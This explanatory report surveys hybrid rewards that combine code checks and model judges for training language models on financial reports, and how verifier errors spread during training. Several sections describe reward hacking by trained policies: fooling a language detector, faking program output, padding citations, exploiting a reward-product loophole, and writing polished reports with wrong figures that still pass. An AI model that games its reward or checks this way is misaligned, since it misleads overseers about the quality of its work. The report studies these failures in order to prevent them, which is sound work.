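Multiplying the four chances gives 94.6%. Without any allowance, a perfect workbook would pass only if the judge made no false alarms on 109 criteria, which has a chance of 0.9818¹⁰⁹, or 13.5%. These numbers would change if false alarms clustered in certain workbooks or if some criteria didn't apply.

The allowance also lets faulty work through, especially because the judge misses about 11% of violations. If a workbook breaks two ultra important criteria, both graded by the judge, the rule should reject it, but there is a 21% chance that the judge misses at least one violation. Poeltl and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate, which was 16% for the best agent, as an upper limit on the share of acceptable workbooks.

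A gate on a written report could have an allowance too. With a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of correct figures, tolerating one failure would raise a perfect 20-figure report's chance of passing from 36% to 74%. But a report with one wrong figure that the checker always catches would go from always failing to passing 38% of the time. MBABench-2.0 limits this risk by excluding the final calculations from the allowance. A report grader could likewise exclude the value per share from the allowance.

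### What other hybrid rewards found

The remaining experiments combine code and model-based scores in different ways, mostly outside finance.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, calculate a reward by adding a rubric score, a judge's overall score and the share of code checks a response passes. The code checks whether the response follows explicit instructions about length, format and required words. When they used the reward to pick the best of several responses, adding the code checks improved overall accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.8 points, depending on which other scores were included, but improved accuracy on precise instructions by 2.7 to 5.2 points.

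The same pattern appeared in training, where code helped with what it could check. With a small DeepSeek model, adding code checks to the other two scores raised accuracy on one test of explicit instructions from 65.7% to 69.2%, while a writing score rose only from 58.4 to 59.3. The code checked no facts, and accuracy on factual comparisons stayed almost the same (79.7% without code and 79.5% with it). A financial checker tests much more of what makes a report correct, so these small overall gains are a poor guide to how much it would add.

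A grader can also give some criteria priority over others instead of just adding them all up. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model on questions about images using a method called RLR³, which labels each criterion essential or additional. The reward is zero if any essential criterion fails, or if two or more are only partly met. Otherwise it is a weighted sum of all the criteria. For Larkmoor, the value per share could be essential and the summary additional, so a good summary could raise the score of a sound report but not of the $28 one.

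RLR³ beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across three datasets. The two methods differ in several ways, so the main results don't isolate the effect of the gate. For the essential criteria, a language model extracts the stated value from the response without seeing the right answer, and code then checks it against that answer. When Yu and colleagues removed the code, accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed, but the share of criteria wrongly passed rose from 11.5% to 15.1% on responses with no final answer and from 18.0% to 21.2% on responses designed to fool the grader.

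Giving the model that reads the responses access to everything, including the expected values, similarly raised wrong passes on responses with no final answer, to 15.7%. A judge given Larkmoor's revenue of $1,200m might credit a report that never states it. Expected values help a judge compare figures, but it may be safer to extract the reported figure first and give the expected value only to the code.

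A plain weighted sum did poorly in mathematics. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) combined a rule-based answer check with a reward model, which is trained to rate each solution on a continuous scale. They tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the check.

| Reward | Problems with easily checked answers | Problems with answers that are hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
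| Weighted sums | 55.9% to 58.7% | 60.2% to 61.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

Summing the two scores worked about as well as using the check alone. HERO, Tao and colleagues' method, uses the check to assign each answer to one of two narrow bands and the reward model to rank answers within each band. At the tightest setting, failing answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing answers score between 0.95 and 1.05. A failing answer can't outscore a passing one because of its style, but the policy can still learn from a group in which every answer fails. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Without this weighting it scored 60.8% and 69.4%, so the bands seem to account for most of the improvement.

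For reports, the bands carry a risk that a hard gate avoids. GRPO often divides the score differences within a group by their standard deviation, as in the formula Bansal and colleagues give. If every report in a group fails, a spread of 0.1 in their scores then influences training as much as a spread of 1 would, and the judge's preferences determine the whole training signal. The policy could learn to write more polished reports that still have the wrong valuation. Weng and colleagues turned this division off in their training.

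In *Unlocking Data Value in Finance*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the only finance model among these experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model, on short questions. Its reward is a format score multiplied by a correctness multiplier. The format score is 1 if the model encloses its reasoning in the right pair of tags and 0 if it uses no tags. The multiplier is 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.5 for anything else.

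A wrong answer in the right format therefore earns 0.5, while a correct answer without tags earns nothing. This floor for formatting gives the model some signal early in training, but it suits financial reports poorly, because their readers care far more about the answer than the tags. The problem rarely arises once a model has learned the format, because only correctness then changes its reward.

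Training raised accuracy on FinQA from 69.8% to 73.3%, and the average over nine financial benchmarks from 72.1 to 74.6. Cao and colleagues don't compare the product with a sum or a gate, so their results don't show that the formula caused the gain. They also kept only questions with answers shorter than 16 tokens, so that a small verifier could grade them reliably, and a report with 40 figures is longer than that.

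### Matching the rule to the error

The combination rule also determines how much a faulty check changes a report's score. Suppose a report on Larkmoor has eight correct figures and a rubric score of 0.9. If a check wrongly flags one figure, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.89 under an equally weighted sum, from 0.90 to 0.79 under a product, and from 0.90 to 0 under a hard gate. With a hard gate, a missed error can also raise the score of a report with one wrong figure from 0 to 0.90. The most reliable checks should therefore control the gates, and the less reliable ones should contribute to a sum.

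| Error | Suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The report cites a filing that doesn't exist | Hard gate | Code can look up the accession number |
| The value per share doesn't follow from the stated inputs | Hard gate, or bands as in HERO | Code can recompute it if the rubric fixes the formula |
| One of many supporting figures is wrong | Sum or product over the required figures | A gate would hide the difference between one error and ten |
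| A correct figure has the wrong citation | Group the figure with its citation | The figure can't earn points without its source |
| An adjusted figure uses debatable adjustments | Sum | Experts may disagree |
| The discussion of risks is thin | Sum | A judge has to decide, and quality is a matter of degree |

Another advantage of grouping a figure with its citation is that the report loses points only once, rather than twice as in a sum, when a misstated figure also fails the citation check. The drawback is that the report gets the same score for a wrong citation as for a wrong figure, although the wrong figure usually does more harm.

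Even checks that look exact can be too unreliable to use as a gate. Tao and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check automatically. The checkers passed at most 1.6% of the wrong answers, but they also passed only 10%, 39% and 68% of the right ones, often rejecting the rest because of formatting. A gate based on the weakest checker would have given a score of zero to 90% of the correct answers. A model trained on hard-to-check problems with only a rule-based reward ended with 47.4% accuracy on ordinary problems, slightly below the 48.2% it started with. HERO, which used a rule-based check but could still rank the answers that failed it, reached 56.8%.

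Checks against filings can fail in the same way. VeriFin wrongly rejects about 6% of GPT-5.5's right answers. If those errors were independent, a gate that requires eight figures to pass would fail about 39% of perfect reports. VeriFin can also abstain when it can't check a figure. The judge can then score that figure as part of the sum, so it doesn't have to pass or fail by default.

The worst case is a wrong expected value, such as a tag that puts Larkmoor's revenue at $1,200 instead of $1,200m. In an equally weighted sum over eight figures, a correct report loses about 0.06. With a hard gate, every correct report scores 0, and only a report that gives annual revenue as $1,200 scores above 0.

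## Training against a judge that makes mistakes

A judge's error rate depends on the reports it grades. The judge in MBABench-2.0 missed about 11% of violations in agents' workbooks, but a policy trained against that judge would soon produce different workbooks. Training makes whatever the judge accepts more likely, including the errors it misses, so a missed error can go from rare to common even though the judge hasn't changed.

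### How a rare error spreads

Suppose a policy writes reports on Larkmoor and similar companies. At the start, 60% of the reports are correct, 4% cite the wrong filing and 36% have other faults. The judge passes every correct report and fails every report with other faults, but it never detects a wrong filing, so it misses 4 of every 40 faulty reports, or 10%.

Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of correct reports, triples the weight of reports that cite the wrong filing, and leaves the rest unchanged. The first two kinds of report earn the same reward, but their multipliers differ because citing one filing for everything could be easier to learn than finding the source of each figure.

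| Round | Correct | Wrong filing | Other faults | Pass rate | Faulty reports that the judge misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 4% | 36% | 64% | 10% |
| 3 | 77% | 17% | 6% | 94% | 75% |
| 5 | 66% | 33% | 1% | 99% | 96% |
| 10 | 21% | 79% | Under 0.1% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The pass rate rises throughout, so the training curve looks like steady progress. The share of correct reports rises at first, then falls.

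If accepted reports, both correct and faulty, doubled each round, 92% of reports would be correct after five rounds. The judge would then miss 78% of faulty reports, mainly because few of the faults it can catch would be left. A rising miss rate therefore doesn't prove that the reports are getting worse.

These errors are systematic because they depend on what the report contains. If the judge instead missed each faulty report at random, with a probability of 10%, all faults would be equally likely to go undetected and the miss rate would stay at 10%.

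### Random and systematic errors in experiments

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs. With probability p, they reversed every test result for a group of sampled programs. A reversed group pushes the policy in the opposite direction, so the average push is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, of its full strength, which is 60% when p = 20%.

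With Qwen3 8B, the average score late in training was within 0.01 of the clean result, 0.890, at every noise rate tested up to 20%. At 30% noise it was 0.02 lower. The true losses could be larger, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

These errors were random, so the policy couldn't exploit them. Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 under clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it rose. They did only one run with each judge.

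*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added systematic errors to a perfect checker for sums with decimals. False alarms, in which the checker rejected correct answers, mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and another inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

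Missed errors did lasting damage. One checker accepted any answer within a set percentage of the correct one, with 10% and 100% tested. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, so almost every sample earned the full reward and learning stalled. Accepting errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, halved the accepted range but led to worse results. A judge that accepted valuations of Larkmoor that were too high, but not ones that were too low, could similarly teach a policy to overvalue companies.

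Another checker accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy added it to solutions that were mostly sound, and its accuracy leveled off early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code followed by made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. How often the policy already used the rewarded behavior, and whether that behavior tended to accompany correct answers, mattered more than the initial error rate, which didn't predict these outcomes.

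### Why the reward can't correct itself

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a formal account. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward. They assume that the check never changes and accepts every correct answer. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

- Average reward = p
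- Share of correct answers = p × (1 − q)

The reward doesn't depend on q, so replacing correct answers with accepted errors leaves it unchanged. At any moment in training, the share of correct answers is falling if

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the loss from a worse mix of accepted answers, and the right side is the gain from higher acceptance. In the Larkmoor example, p has little room to rise after round 5, but q rises from 34% to 79%, so most of the correct reports disappear.

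An accepted error doesn't always spread. In one of their examples, the policy has a separate adjustable score for each of three answers: one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected. Training then favors whichever accepted answer is already more common, so an error that started at 4% would become less common relative to a correct answer that started at 60%. But in a language model, answers share parameters, and a change that makes correct answers more likely can increase the likelihood of accepted errors even more. The tripling in the Larkmoor example assumes this kind of effect.

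In their simulations, the change in correctness also depended on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. Correctness improved when 10% were wrong, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%.

They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two right and the earlier digits wrong. After training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The model had already been shown the shortcut, because 30% of the examples used to prepare it were wrong answers that the check would accept.

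Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor can't reliably detect such errors from the training record alone, which contains the prompts, answers, verdicts and anything computed from them. The record would look the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong. A monitor with outside knowledge, such as Larkmoor's filings, could tell the two cases apart.

### Weak and strong judges with rubrics

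*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how judge errors change during training in medicine and science, not finance. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its grades were not used as rewards.

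| Judge and field | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The middle column is a share of all verdicts. The last column covers only criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint but not 25 steps earlier, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. The rise in the last column shows that the weak judge's credits became less reliable during training. In medicine, the rise was about as large for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

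The weak judge's rewards kept rising after the panel's scores had leveled off. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. The Larkmoor examples show how each could affect a numeric criterion.

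| Judge's mistake | Share | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits a criterion when the answer meets only part of it | 36% | Passes "states revenue growth and both years' revenue" for the growth rate alone |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 35% | Passes "states the operating margin" because the report gives operating income and revenue |
| Accepts something related but different | 29% | Accepts operating income as EBITDA |

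The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each kind made up a similar share of both judges' mistakes, and those shares barely changed during training. A developer could therefore look for these kinds of mistakes before training.

The rubric's flaws still affected training when the judge was strong. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's for 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales without the rubric, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so the model could raise its score by adding material. The strong judge did roughly halve the loss of overall quality in medicine, and reduced it even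 more in science.

The panel makes mistakes too. Its members scored about 80% when compared with human experts, using an F1 averaged over passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same, so it may have been right in some of the cases where it gave credit and the panel did not.

### Damage against an exact standard

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) didn't need a panel in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* because their task has an exact answer. A model is given a request that a software access policy allowed or blocked, and it explains the decision by citing features such as the tool or the user's role. There are ten features and 124,416 possible requests, so code can work out exactly which features decided each case. The task is far from financial reporting, and the largest models they trained had only about 4 billion parameters.

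The exact score rewards an explanation for citing the deciding features and no others. Copies of the model were trained on this score and on flawed versions of it. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

| Reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| No training on a reward | 0.731 |
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
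| Whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Exact score, with each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Exact score, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Exact score, with a language model reading the citations | 0.865 |

The third reward has no penalty for extra features, so the policy padded its explanations. One explanation cited eight features when three decided the case. In the first run, this reward ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. A citation check for financial reports could have the same flaw if it passed any figure that appeared in at least one cited filing. A policy could then cite Larkmoor's last five 10-Ks after every number.

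Random misreading did more damage here than the noise in the programming experiment. With ten features and a 15% error rate for each, about 80% of explanations have at least one feature misread. The same problem could arise with a report that contains many figures.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm in its single run because its errors rarely changed which explanation ranked higher. Arunkumar and colleagues tested each flawed check for ranking errors in advance, using pairs of explanations with known scores. The check that led to padding ranked the worse explanation higher 20.8% of the time and tended to score explanations too high. For the same amount of misranking, checks that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

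In ten replication runs with different software and hardware, training with the check that led to padding always lowered the true score relative to exact training, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. None of the several explanations tested accounted for the difference.

### Filtering lucky returns

In the financial case, the reward itself is noisy. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to pick stocks from daily market news, with a reward based on how far the picks beat an index over the next ten days. Anyone can verify that number, but a good return may be luck, so they also had a judge check the reasoning.

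The check starts by finding passages in the news that mention the chosen stocks and keeping those most similar to the model's output. The judge then scores three things: whether the passages support the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the passages support the decision. The average is s, a number from 0 to 1. With r as the return relative to the index, Sun and colleagues compared two rewards:

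- Sum: r + 2s
- Asymmetric product: r × (0.5 + s) for a gain, and r × (2 − s) for a loss

The sum adds the same bonus for good reasoning whatever the return. The second reward has two formulas because a plain product, r × s, would give worse reasoning a higher reward when the stocks lose money.

| Return | Reasoning score | Plain product | Asymmetric product |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 points | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
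| +4 points | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| −4 points | 0.9 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| −4 points | 0.2 | −0.8 | −7.2 |

The policy exploited this loophole. With the plain product, its average reasoning score was 0.711 on gains but 0.578 on losses. With the asymmetric product, the average score on losses was 0.966.

They trained only on Chinese market data and tested on both markets from July to October 2025.

| Reward | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US |
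|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.6% | 0.897 | 16.9% | 0.774 |
| Return only | 37.6% | 0.437 | 12.6% | 0.659 |
| Sum | 39.4% | 0.956 | 11.4% | 0.758 |
| Asymmetric product | 37.8% | 0.974 | 15.3% | 0.777 |

Training on returns alone halved the reasoning score in China, and both combined rewards prevented that. The asymmetric product transferred to the US better than the sum, but the untrained model earned more there than any trained version. Four months of returns is too little data to separate skill from luck.

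The reasoning scores are weaker evidence than they look because the reported measure is also part of the reward. A score of 0.974 could mean that the reasoning is sound or that the policy has learned to write text the judge scores highly. The policy's text also influences which passages the judge receives, so those passages may leave out evidence against a stock. Sun and colleagues leave open whether longer training would teach the model to get around the check.

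### Moving numeric criteria to code

Code should replace the judge for criteria that have a filed value or a fixed formula, such as Larkmoor's revenue, its growth rate and the step from enterprise value to value per share. Code should also check whether the cited filing exists and contains the figure. An exact comparison is harder for a policy to exploit than a judge's reading, as long as the tolerance covers little more than rounding and is the same in both directions. Criteria with several parts should become separate checks, and a citation should name one filing, or only the filings that a calculation needs.

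Code makes systematic errors too. If an expected value is wrong, the code rewards the same wrong number every time, so experts should check these values before training. Developers should also track the share of claims the code can't check. If it rises, the policy may be learning to phrase figures in ways the code can't interpret, which would have much the same effect as becoming vague.

The judge still has to grade the criteria that code can't decide. Before training, developers can give the judge pairs of reports, one sound and one with a planted fault, and see how often it prefers the faulty one.

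### Auditing the judge during training

A second judge from another developer can regrade the criteria that the first has only recently started to credit, where new exploits should appear. Experts can also check a random sample of the current policy's reports that the judge has passed. The sample has to be large enough. If 3% of accepted reports share a fault, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At 1%, the chance is 63%. Experts need to repeat these audits because a sample can miss a fault that later spreads.

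Audits can also correct the training. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker at one step in ten largely rescued runs that would have stalled, but the collapsing run needed it at every second step. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted training to make the errors they found less likely. Correctness reached 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without audits. But those audits were always right and the check had one simple blind spot, while experts reading financial reports would make mistakes and face many kinds of fault.

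If audit results feed into the reward, the policy is also trained against the auditor, so some audits should be used only for measurement.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe a warning sign that doesn't need a second judge. They let the policy see the rubric, sampled its answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so it could help a developer decide when to stop training, though it doesn't identify which reports are wrong.

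A second judge can't expose a mistake that it shares with the first, and neither judge will find a wrong expected value if both rely on it. An audit that applies the same rubric can't show that the rubric omits something important. To look for omissions, analysts could compare reports from before and after training without seeing the rubric or knowing which is which.
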